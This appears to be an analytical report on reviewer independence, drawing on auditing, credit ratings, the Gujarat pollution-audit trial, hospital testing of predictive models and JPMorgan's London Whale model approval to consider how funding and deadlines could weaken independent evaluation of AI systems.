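Resource dependence theory explains how a funder can influence a reviewer even if nobody makes an offer or a threat. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, who set out the theory in their 1978 book *The External Control of Organizations*, argued that organisations respond to whoever controls the resources they need. An organisation depends more on a supplier if the resource is important, the supplier can choose who gets it, and there are few alternatives.

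Access to an unreleased model meets all these conditions. A reviewer cannot work without it, the developer decides who gets it, and nobody else can supply it. A university laboratory with its own grant may be financially independent of an AI company but still depend on the company's goodwill for its next test, so its researchers might choose their words carefully without being asked.

A company also depends on its evaluator if customers or regulators insist on that evaluator's report. OpenAI's staff had this kind of power over the company in 2023, when they had no formal say in who ran it but could threaten to leave.

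The theory is vaguer than the economic models. It doesn't give a figure for how much dependence is too much, and almost any concession can look like dependence in hindsight. It is most useful for identifying resources that a written charter leaves out.

### Five routes around a reviewer

The four accounts suggest five ways to override a reviewer while leaving the written powers in place.

| Route | What management might do | Effect on the review |
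|---|---|---|
| Starving it of resources | Cut posts, or give the computing power to a product team | The reviewer discovers fewer faults |
| Narrowing its scope | Pay only for tests on an agreed list | The reviewer never looks where the fault is |
| Shortening its time | Announce the launch date before testing begins | The reviewer makes a cursory check |
| Tying its pay to the product | Pay reviewers in shares or launch bonuses | An adverse finding costs the reviewer money |
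| Ending its contract or post | Decline to renew, or reorganise the team | The reviewer goes, and its successor takes the hint |

Urgency can lead to a cursory review even when everyone acts in good faith. Aghion and Tirole consider a product that will become obsolete on a known date. Each week of investigation is a week of lost sales, so the principal investigates for less time when the product's life is short. If she trusts the agent enough, she approves without checking. Developers replace AI models within months, so even a conscientious committee would face this pressure.

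An agent whose superior would dislike his project may also gain by submitting it late, when she has less time to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole only sketch this possibility, but they suggest that a late proposal could be a warning sign and deserve close attention. A committee that receives test results two days before a launch might therefore ask for more time than usual, even though it will be under great pressure to finish quickly.

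Pay can influence a reviewer even if it includes no bonus for silence. Suppose a reviewer holds $2 million of her company's shares, and halting a release would reduce their value by 5%. A finding that halted the release would cost her $100,000. She may report it anyway, but she would fail the Federal Reserve's 2011 test of having no stake in the result.

When one way of applying pressure is blocked, management can often use another. The board's control over internal audit's budget and leadership makes it harder for management to openly cut the auditor's funding or dismiss the auditor, but it does less to stop management from setting a launch date that leaves four days for testing. Similarly, a safety team might have a guaranteed number of staff but have to ask the engineers for computing power.

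### Reputation, professional norms and legal liability

Companies have long paid their own financial auditors, but the evidence doesn't show that they always get their way. *How Independent Are the Independent Auditors?* covered 1,800 audits that the eight largest American firms carried out between 1971 and 1973. In 14% of them, the auditor qualified its opinion on substantive grounds, meaning that it publicly declined to endorse the accounts in full. The 600 clients changed auditors only 23 times, mostly when growing companies moved from a small firm to a large one. Clients evidently did not dismiss auditors in large numbers for unfavourable opinions. But the threat of dismissal could have influenced auditors without being carried out, and the 14% figure doesn't show how many audits deserved a qualified opinion.

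Auditors may even be stricter with the clients who matter most. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that, among companies in possible financial distress, auditors' local offices were more likely to give larger clients a "going concern" report, meaning the auditor doubts that the company can stay in business. In a broader sample, larger clients also had smaller accruals, which suggests that they had less room to manipulate their earnings. The study attributes this strictness to auditors protecting their reputations, but fear of liability may explain part of it, since the collapse of a large client tends to bring larger lawsuits.

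Competition between auditors seems to weaken their position. Geng, Zhang and Zhou (2019) studied this using the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, which reduced competition more in some American cities than in others. They found that clients paid more for bank loans where auditors competed harder, especially if outside monitoring was weak or the client was important to its auditor's income. This fits DeAngelo's worry, since lenders seem to charge more when they have reason to doubt an audit, but loan prices are only indirect evidence about the audits.

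The more recent evidence is fairly reassuring. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) found that material misstatements in American public companies' accounts have been relatively rare since 2007, at least compared with a common threshold of 5%. Of the 20 audit committee members they interviewed, 19 called audit quality in the market strong. Audit committees choose the auditors, so they are hardly neutral judges, and the statistics include only misstatements that someone has found. Still, these figures would be hard to explain if paying clients routinely corrupted their auditors.

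Concern for reputation should outweigh funding pressure when a reviewer has many clients who value strictness and would hear about a failure. Auditors have such clients because investors and lenders want accounts they can trust. A reputation for strictness helps an AI evaluator less if its clients mainly want quick approval. Publicity also matters. *Audit Retendering and Mandatory Auditor Rotation* (2019) shows, in a theoretical model of companies that put their audit contract out to tender, that a decision to keep or replace the auditor gives investors extra information. Outsiders get no such information when a company quietly drops an AI evaluator.

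Professional norms are strongest when reviewers can walk away without losing much. Smith School of Business' *Client Confusion* describes a time when auditors were happy to give up clients because they had more work than they could manage. From the mid-1970s there were more auditors than clients needed. Governments also let firms advertise and solicit each other's clients, and eased the rules that had made auditors charge at least the full cost of an engagement. Auditors still had the same professional duties, but acting on them could now lose them more money. A safety researcher with offers from other employers is in a position like that of the earlier auditors, unless she would lose her visa or unvested shares by leaving.

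Legal liability should outweigh funding pressure when an injured party can prove a loss and trace it to the reviewer. In 1992 Phar-Mor, the largest discount drugstore chain in the United States, filed for bankruptcy protection after a huge fraud was discovered. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* recounts that its former auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, had failed to detect manipulations that overstated earnings by $985 million over three years. A federal jury found the firm liable to a group of investors on fraud charges, but the threat of such a verdict had not been enough to make the audit effective. The investors had audited accounts and a measurable financial loss to support their case. Someone harmed by an AI system may find it much harder to show that a particular missed test caused the harm, or that the evaluator owed them anything.

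These forces mostly affect a reviewer who already knows about a fault and is deciding whether to report it. They have much less effect if management has prevented the reviewer from finding it. The Phar-Mor verdict shows that a court can hold an outside auditor responsible for what it missed, but an in-house team rarely faces that risk itself. If the team asked for 10,000 test runs and received 500, it can honestly report that it found no serious fault. Its members can do so without breaking any professional rule, and their reputations will probably survive.

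## What do experiments and surveys show about money and monitoring?

The theories of DeAngelo and of Aghion and Tirole imply that reviewers who depend on the people they review will discover fewer faults and report fewer of those they discover. The theories don't predict how large the effect is. Studies of ordinary audits can't easily measure it, since nobody knows what a more independent auditor would have found at the same company in the same year. Four economists addressed this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat. They changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors at some factories, left the old rules in place at others, and sent engineers to remeasure the pollution at both groups.

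### Pollution audits in Gujarat before the trial

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the plant's air emissions and waste water. They then sent a report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

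Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed before the study that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report.

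Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost about $800. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

### What the researchers changed

The trial covered the 2009 and 2010 audits of all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one as a control group.

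| | Usual system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid the auditor | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee | Whatever the two agreed, about $480 on average | $900 in the first year; $700 to $1,050 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Who checked the auditor | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which re-measured a random 20% of readings without warning |

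The colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same methods, usually ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year the researchers used these re-checks to set the auditors' pay. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, so the average stayed at $900.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of control plants. They didn't warn the auditors there or pass the results to the regulator. The researchers could therefore compare auditors' reports with actual pollution under both systems.

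### False reports fell by about 80%

Auditors under the usual system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particulate matter, a mixture of fine particles and droplets. In the re-checks, 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Careless measurement would have produced errors on both sides of the limit. The auditors appear to have made up figures low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention.

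Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group reported about 85% of readings as within the limit, while the re-checks found 56%. The researchers use this difference of 29 percentage points to measure false reports of compliance. Under the changed system it shrank to about 5 points, a fall of 81%. Some false reporting remained at these plants, where 39% of the auditors' readings for particulate matter still lay just under the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

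The improvement doesn't seem to come from attracting more honest auditors, because the same firm could apparently report accurately at one plant and make up figures at another, depending on who was paying and who might check. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Within the same firm, a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at a plant under the changed system. The comparison with the re-checks pointed in the same direction but was less certain because the sample was smaller.

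About six months after the last audits, a survey found that plants under the changed system also polluted less. Their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread.) Readings varied so widely that, for one common measure of water pollution, even 0.13 standard deviations amounted to 27 milligrams per litre, when the legal limit was 30.

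A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of that average effect, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think the extreme readings were real, since those plants had long records of violations. Water pollution fell, with no clear change in air pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance.

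Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because they faced the greatest risk of punishment. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities more than 70% of the time. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to spend money on filters, even if its auditor now told the truth.

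### Why the trial cannot separate the parts of the package

All the treated plants got random assignment, central payment, a higher fixed fee and re-checks together, with accuracy pay added in the second year. The trial therefore shows that the whole package worked, but not how much each part contributed. Testing every combination of the four original parts would have split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too few to measure anything well.

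Another reason to keep the parts together is that each one protects the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor could win business with a reputation for leniency, even if the payment came from a central pool. An auditor assigned at random could still accept a bribe if nobody checked the readings. Re-checks would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

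The researchers found weaker evidence about individual parts of the treatment. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when accuracy pay began, while the control group showed no such jump. This suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own, provided that nothing else changed at the treated plants then. Re-checks may also have had their own effect. When the colleges began visiting control plants, audit firms that had recently had a client re-checked became more accurate at other control plants, even though those plants still chose and paid their auditors.

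The higher fee could have mattered only in combination with other parts. If extra income alone made audit firms more honest, firms working under both systems would have become more honest at every plant, and they didn't. But a well-paid auditor has more to lose from being struck off, so the higher fee may have made auditors fear the re-checks more.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the changes cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner water and air. But they followed the plants for only two years, and warned that the engineers doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

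### Bias among auditors who are trying to be fair

In DeAngelo's account, the auditor knows about the fault and decides whether to report it. The Gujarat auditors seem to have behaved much like that. A reviewer can also sincerely reach a convenient conclusion, in which case a larger penalty for lying may not help.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this with 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms. Nine of the auditors later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five invented cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer, such as when a company should record revenue. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the rest that they worked for an outside investor considering an investment in the company. Everyone then judged whether the company's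 accounts complied with the rules, and what the right figures would be.

Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The probability of a gap this large arising by chance was 3.7%. It amounts to less than half a case out of five, so the effect was modest. The auditors' own valuations also leaned towards whoever had supposedly hired them, but Moore and colleagues didn't count that difference as statistically significant. (The test statistic and the probability that they print for it don't match, so one of them is probably a misprint.)

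Any effect at all is surprising, because no company was paying these auditors and none of them would have to defend a verdict to a client. They also had reason to be on guard against bias, since they had recently joined from Arthur Andersen after its conviction for obstructing justice and had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias". A real client who could withdraw a fee might have more influence. But the auditors were judging five invented cases on a questionnaire, without the colleagues, working papers and second opinions that might correct their bias in practice.

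Two more experiments, with members of the public, tested whether people could set their bias aside when they could earn money by doing so. In one, 112 people played the buyer or seller of a company, or an agent advising one of them. The agents first gave a public valuation, which they had a reason to tilt towards their side. They then gave the experimenters a private valuation, and could earn an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of eight professors.

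The agents' private valuations were also biased, so Moore and colleagues concluded that the agents believed their own figures and were not merely exaggerating in public. The $3 bonus was small and the players were not professionals, so stronger rewards might work better on trained reviewers.

This makes the Gujarat result look more hopeful for settings where reviewers misreport deliberately than for those where they are sincerely biased. A pollution auditor who invents a reading knows it is invented and can stop when the incentive is gone. The accounting cases called for judgement, and an auditor who leans towards a client in such a case may not notice the bias. Changing who pays could still help with sincere bias, because it changes whom the reviewer is inclined to favour, but penalties and re-checks would probably help less.

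### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. The two best-known American agencies, Moody's and Standard and Poor's (S&P), used to charge the investors who read the ratings, but later began charging the issuers, the companies that sell the bonds and want high grades. Jiang and colleagues explain that Moody's made the change in 1970 and S&P in 1974.

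For those four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds while different people paid them. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used Moody's rating of each bond as a benchmark for S&P's. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while it still charged investors, and rose to match them after it started charging issuers. Comparing ratings of the same bond helps rule out a general improvement in companies' finances as the cause, because that should have raised both agencies' ratings.

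Ratings also rose where funding pressure would be strongest. S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds that promised larger fees or had lower credit quality. A safe company would have got a good rating anyway, so it had less reason to care whether its agency was lenient.

But the higher ratings may also have been more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that once issuers paid agencies, their default predictions became more accurate and timely relative to those of agencies that investors paid. On this reading, S&P had previously been too pessimistic. An issuer that pays for its rating may be more willing to share internal financial information, which would matter most for risky companies, whose prospects are hardest to judge from outside. Higher ratings for weaker bonds are therefore consistent with both leniency and better information.

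Defaults are a better test than a comparison of two agencies' ratings because they show what happened to the bonds. But an agency can be more accurate on average and still favour its most profitable clients. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings of the same companies was wider where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

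They also cite a study of a single agency by Griffin and Tang from the same year. The agency's internal surveillance team judged collateralised debt obligations (securities built from bundles of loans) more accurately than the team closer to the business, and the difference between the two teams predicted later downgrades. Issuers' money supported both teams, which suggests that a reviewer's distance from the people who win the business matters as well as who pays the organisation.

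### How many hospitals test their predictive models?

Pollution auditors and rating agencies have to produce an assessment, but an organisation that deploys AI can often skip the check altogether. American hospitals use predictive models to estimate, for example, which patients are likely to miss an appointment or develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Most of them use models from the company that supplies their electronic health records. The company may have trained these models on patients at other hospitals, and *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* warns that accuracy can fall for some patients when local conditions differ from the training data. A hospital can find out whether this has happened only by testing the model on its own patients' records, which researchers call local evaluation.

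Paige Nong and her colleagues published national figures on hospitals' use and testing of predictive models in *Health Affairs* in 2025. The figures come from 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey, according to the University of Minnesota, where Nong works. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning more errors for some groups of patients than for others. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger hospital system or built their own models. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health described a growing divide between hospitals with greater financial resources and the rest.

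These figures probably overstate how many hospitals did no testing. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed the same survey for the US government in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. They separated hospitals that tested all or most of their models from those that tested only some or a few. In 2023, 63% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, very close to Nong's figures. Including hospitals that tested only some or a few raises the shares to 80% and 73%. So most hospitals could test a model, but many didn't test every one.

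By 2024 more hospitals were testing most of their models, but the increase was almost entirely among members of hospital systems.

| Hospitals that tested all or most of their predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy: all hospitals using models | 63% | 71% |
| For accuracy: members of a hospital system | 66% | 76% |
| For accuracy: independent hospitals | 44% | 41% |
| For bias: all hospitals using models | 44% | 57% |
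| For bias: members of a hospital system | 46% | 62% |
| For bias: independent hospitals | 30% | 31% |

Only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive models in 2024. That leaves about 170 in the sample, so the small fall in their accuracy testing may be chance, but they clearly didn't share in the improvement. One likely reason is that a test costs much the same however many hospitals use the result. If testing a sepsis model costs $50,000, a system with ten hospitals pays $5,000 for each, while an independent hospital pays the whole amount. The survey question also let hospitals count tests on data from their wider health system, so some system members may have reported a test that nobody ran on their own patients.

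Factors other than money could also explain the gap. Hospitals that used the market-leading record system were more likely to test for accuracy (80%, compared with 52% of those using other systems), perhaps because that system makes testing easier. A hospital with enough data scientists to build a model already employs people who can test one. The surveys show which hospitals test but not why, and no experiment has measured the effect of money by funding testing at some hospitals and not others.

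In the 2024 survey, 15% of hospitals using predictive models answered "don't know" when asked about accuracy testing, and only about 3% said they had tested none of them. The person answering was usually the chief information officer or someone else who knew the hospital's technology well. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested a model that doctors rely on, a bad result is unlikely to reach someone who could switch the model off.

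In 2024, 66% of hospitals reported having a committee or task force for predictive AI, and 74% said more than one person or body was accountable for evaluating models. Chang and colleagues compare this to the three lines of defence in banking. The comparison is generous, because the second most common answer, at 60%, was the heads of divisions and departments, who may use the models and benefit from them. Sharing responsibility among several people doesn't provide an independent check unless at least one of them is outside the department.

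All these figures are self-reported, and about half of the hospitals didn't reply. The surveys don't cover how good the tests were or whether a hospital ever stopped using a model because of a test.

Hospitals have since adopted more AI, but the newest national study has no new figures on testing. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports on answers from 2,203 hospitals in 2025. It found that 81% used AI of some kind and 77% used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier. Generative AI produces new text, such as notes of a doctor's conversation with a patient. Hospitals in the top fifth for operating margin were 13 percentage points more likely than others to use predictive models, after adjusting for other characteristics such as size.

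The figures for 2024 are therefore the best guide to testing, but they cover only predictive models. Generated text is harder to check than a prediction. A hospital can compare a sepsis score with whether the patient developed sepsis, whereas someone has to read a generated note and compare it with what was said in the room.

### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat re-checks worked because a second team could measure the same thing. Sulphur dioxide from a chimney is measured in a standard unit against a legal limit, and another engineer who returns ten days later should get a similar reading unless the plant has changed something. Some reviews of AI systems can be repeated in the same way. For example, two teams that run the same sepsis model on the same patient records should get the same error rates. An organisation or a regulator could copy almost all of the Gujarat scheme for these reviews,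 including the random re-checks and pay for accuracy.

Even then, a re-check tests only the number that the reviewer chose to report. In the invented example of the referral letters, the 4% and 0.8% error rates were both accurate, so a second team would have confirmed whichever one it was asked to check. The Gujarat regulator avoided this problem because the rules already specified which pollutants to measure and where.

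Many of the risks that AI companies review have no agreed measure like milligrams per litre. Two competent teams might honestly disagree about how much a model would help someone plan a cyberattack, or whether its safeguards are good enough, so a gap between their reports wouldn't show that either had been lenient. These questions are closer to the accounting cases, where the auditors favoured an imaginary client without any payment.

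A panel of experts could provide a benchmark where no measurement exists, as the eight professors did for Moore and colleagues. But the agents in that experiment stayed biased even though they could earn money by matching the panel. An evaluator offered a larger bonus might also try to predict the panel's judgement instead of examining the model.

Random assignment and central payment don't depend on measurement, so they look easier to transfer. But Gujarat offers no evidence that they work without re-checks, and Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to be weak on their own. Random assignment also needs enough qualified evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, all doing much the same standard job. For more complex work, such as financial audits, Duflo and colleagues suggested assigning auditors for longer than a year so they have time to learn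 about the client. Evaluators would probably also need time to learn how an AI company trains and uses its models.

Honest reports also need someone to act on them. In Gujarat, the regulator had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten in the year before the trial, so the dirtiest plants had reason to take an accurate reading seriously. An AI company that faced no penalty for a bad evaluation might accept an independent evaluator, publish the report and release the model anyway.

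## How did a trading unit's needs get past model review at JPMorgan?

In January 2012 the model reviewers at JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, approved a new model for measuring the risk of one trading portfolio. The unit that ran the portfolio had written the model and needed it within days. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year. The press called the case the London Whale, after the nickname of a trader in the bank's London office whose positions were large enough to move the market.

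The model was a set of spreadsheets and used no AI, but the federal guidance on reviewing it also covered banks' machine-learning models. A task force of the bank's managers published its account in January 2013. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations followed in March with a report of about 300 pages, based partly on the bank's internal emails. The two accounts agree on most of the facts but differ on how much the people in charge were to blame.

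### A breached limit and a model that would cure it

The unit was the Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. In December 2011 the bank's executives told the CIO to reduce the capital the bank had to hold against its positions. The traders estimated that selling a large part of the portfolio would cost roughly $500 million. They added offsetting positions instead, and the portfolio's net face value tripled in three months, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

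Value at risk is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should not exceed over a set period, at a chosen level of confidence. If a portfolio's one-day value at risk is $100 million at 95% confidence, the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in 20.

In mid-January the portfolio pushed the CIO over its limit of $95 million and the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The bank stayed over its limit for four days. On 23 January the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary limit of $140 million for the bank until 31 January. According to the request for his approval, a better model was almost ready and should cut the CIO's figure by 44%.

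The CIO's staff had started work on that model in 2011, before the emergency, because the traders and the unit's own risk managers thought the old model overstated the portfolio's risk, and because new capital rules were coming. Patrick Hagan, a mathematician in the London office, built it. He had never built a value-at-risk model before, and he asked for more support than he got. He reported to Javier Martin-Artajo, who also supervised the portfolio's traders.

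The breach made a slow project urgent. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes an email from the task force's report in which the modeller's boss, a trader, told him to "keep the pressure on" the bank's model validators. The email was sent on the day Dimon raised the limit. The Model Review Group approved the model on 30 January, one day before the temporary limit ran out. The CIO's value at risk for 27 January was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one, so the CIO was back under its limit without having cut its positions.

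### What the reviewers knew when they said yes

The reviewers had noted that running the model was error-prone because someone had to copy data by hand from one spreadsheet to another. They approved the model on condition that the CIO automate the process at about the same time. The task force later found that the reviewers had no basis for thinking the CIO could do this so quickly, and that nobody checked whether it had.

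The second weakness was the back-test, which compares a model's past estimates with the gains and losses that followed. Each daily estimate needed records of positions for the previous 264 trading days, so a proper test over several months needed well over a year of records, which the CIO didn't have. The reviewers accepted a limited test and did not analyse its results closely. Nobody ran a longer test after approval.

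After these two decisions, the group's main safeguard was the CIO's promise to improve the model, and the CIO had little reason to hurry once it had approval. Each decision looks defensible by itself, because banks often put a model into use with improvements still to come, and a reviewer who insisted on perfect data would approve very little.

### The error in the formula

In early May, with losses mounting, the bank examined the model again and found mistakes in the spreadsheets. Hagan had meant to measure how much a price had moved by dividing the change by the average of the old and new values, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum.

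If a value rises from 100 to 102, dividing the change by the average, 101, gives a movement of about 2%. Dividing by the sum, 202, gives about 1%. The formula therefore halved every movement it was applied to and made the market look half as volatile. The task force thought this had lowered the value at risk, but could not say by how much, because it did not know when the error had entered the spreadsheets or whether it affected every instrument. Some of the drop from $132 million to $66 million may have been the correction Hagan intended.

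On 13 April the bank reported that the CIO's average value at risk in the first quarter was $67 million, without mentioning that it had changed the model. On 10 May it went back to the old model and restated the figure as $129 million. On the same day, according to an order by the SEC, the American securities regulator, the bank disclosed a loss of about $2 billion since the start of the second quarter.

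A correct model might not have prevented the loss. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and the usual response was to raise the limit, question the measure or carry on. In February a different model estimated the worst loss over a year at $6.3 billion, close to the eventual loss, and a senior risk manager in the CIO wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". If executives had seen $132 million every morning, they might still have approved another increase in the limit, but they would have had to do so knowingly.

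### Which powers the reviewers had

JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a set of slides for investors, describes the Model Review Group as independent. That was fair as a description of the reporting line, since the group sat outside the CIO. The traders did not set the reviewers' pay or budget, and the CIO needed their approval. But the reviewers lacked most of what would have made a refusal easy to defend.

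| What a reviewer needs | What the Model Review Group had |
|---|---|
| Ability to refuse | Yes, on paper. It used this power to attach conditions instead |
| Time | About two months from the formal submission in late November, with a deadline at the end that suited the CIO |
| Evidence | Too few records of past positions for a full back-test |
| Staff | Unclear for the group itself; the modeller lacked support, and the CIO's own risk team was understaffed |
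| Standing | Weak. The traders pressed it for a result, and nobody made the CIO meet its conditions |

Management had in effect shortened the review, which is one way to get around reviewers without changing their written powers. Nobody needed to order the group to approve. If it had refused on 30 January, the CIO would have had to cut its positions at a loss or ask Dimon for a second extension, and the reviewers would have had to justify that outcome with a back-test that gave little evidence either way.

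The CIO's own risk managers, who were meant to be the second of the bank's three lines of control, were in a weaker position. The unit's risk committee met three times in 2011, and nobody from outside the CIO attended regularly. A separate group inside the CIO checked the prices that traders put on their positions. The SEC found that this group was understaffed and let the traders influence its tests. This second internal check therefore failed in the same months and for similar reasons.

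### What "effective challenge" requires

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had issued guidance on this problem in April 2011, nine months before the approval. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. Its central principle is "effective challenge", which the regulators defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get them fixed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

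Reviewers have stronger incentives to challenge a model when they are separate from its developers and when pay and company culture reward criticism. The Model Review Group did fairly well by this standard, because it had not built the model and no one has shown that its members stood to gain from the CIO's trades.

Competence means enough technical knowledge to find the faults. The record here is mixed, since the reviewers recognised that the manual process was risky but missed the wrong formula in it. Even a reviewer who knew statistics very well might not have checked every cell of the spreadsheet in the last week of January.

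Influence is the power to make people act on the findings. The regulators wrote that it comes from explicit authority, stature within the organisation and support from senior management. The group had the authority but seems to have had much less stature and support, because the CIO ignored the automation condition for three months without consequence.

Strength in one of the three parts doesn't make up for weakness in another. A skilled and impartial reviewer achieves nothing if the business ignores her, and an influential reviewer who can't tell a good model from a bad one does harm.

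### Why guidance already in force did not stop the approval

JPMorgan could point to nearly everything the guidance called for: a review group outside the business, a formal submission, a back-test and a written list of conditions. Under the guidance, a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies, or should use it only under very tight constraints until it has fixed them. Reviewers who were already under pressure to approve the model had to decide whether a manual process and a thin back-test were significant deficiencies. The conditions did not restrict how the CIO could use the model in the meantime.

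Outside supervisors could have tested whether the challenge inside the bank was real. According to the Senate subcommittee, the OCC received reports of the January breach and of the new model that would sharply lower the CIO's figure, but did not look into either at the time. The Federal Reserve's office of inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2014) found that the New York branch had planned examinations of the CIO in 2008 and 2010 but carried out neither, partly because of competing priorities and limited resources. The bank's internal supervisors were short of resources too. The inspector general could not say whether the planned examinations would have caught the later failures.

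### Was it pressure or incompetence?

The case also has a more innocent reading, in which an inexperienced modeller with too little help made a mistake in a formula and busy reviewers missed it. In July 2012 JPMorgan Chase told investors that the CIO's judgement, execution and escalation had been poor, and that scrutiny had not kept up with the portfolio. The CIO had started the project well before the breach, and its staff apparently believed that the lower figure was more accurate. Nobody has produced evidence that anyone introduced the error deliberately. Dimon might have approved a second extension as quickly as the first, so the deadline may have been less firm than it looked.

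The Senate subcommittee was much harsher, concluding that the bank had played down the portfolio's risk by raising limits and changing models when it should have reduced its positions. The subcommittee was investigating whether regulators needed to be tougher on derivatives, so it had some reason to look for a pattern.

The task force, by contrast, had reason to play down pressure from the business, since an internal inquiry would naturally prefer to blame clumsy spreadsheets. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, called the exercise an "inside job" and noted that its view of Dimon's responsibility was consistent with Dimon's own. Yet the task force published the email about keeping up the pressure. It also found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of it, and may have been readier to overlook the model's operational flaws. These admissions deserve more weight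 than the general tone of the task force's report because they went against the bank's interest.

Incompetence explains why the formula was wrong, but not why the reviewers approved the model that day, after writing down its weaknesses. They knew about the copying and pasting and the limited back-test. With more time, they could have asked for the missing records or watched the old and new models run side by side for a month. The pressure probably affected when they approved the model more than whether they approved it, since they might have missed the formula error in March too.

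The error may also have survived partly because it lowered the CIO's value at risk. The CIO wanted a lower figure, and everyone had been told to expect a large fall. If the spreadsheet had doubled the figure instead, the traders would have checked every cell immediately. Such uneven scrutiny doesn't require bad faith. The accountants in Moore and colleagues' experiment were biased towards an imaginary client without meaning to be. However, one error is not enough to establish a pattern.

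### What the bank changed afterwards

The bank's directors ran their own review and agreed with the substance of the task force's report. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) summarises their recommendations, which mostly concern the standing of the risk function. The board's risk committee would have to approve the hiring or firing of the chief risk officer. It would also get more systematic reports on model approvals and large breaches of limits. The directors would spell out to management the capabilities, stature and independence they expected of risk staff. Internal audit would hire people with risk expertise and examine the risk function more regularly.

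The directors went less far on pay, where the committee would only be consulted about the chief risk officer's compensation. This resembles the limited say that boards have over the pay of a head of internal audit. The summary also includes no minimum time for reviewing a model and no automatic penalty for a business that ignores a reviewer's conditions, although the January review had failed on those points.

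The directors cut Dimon's pay for 2012 from $23 million to $11.5 million, and the bank replaced the CIO's senior managers and recovered pay from those most directly involved. It also accepted orders from the Federal Reserve and the OCC that required many of the same reforms. The bank still earned a record $21.3 billion in 2012. A loss this large would have ruined many smaller firms, leaving their reviewers no chance to do better.

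### The guidance since April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026) introduces. The agencies also withdrew related documents, including 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old framework.

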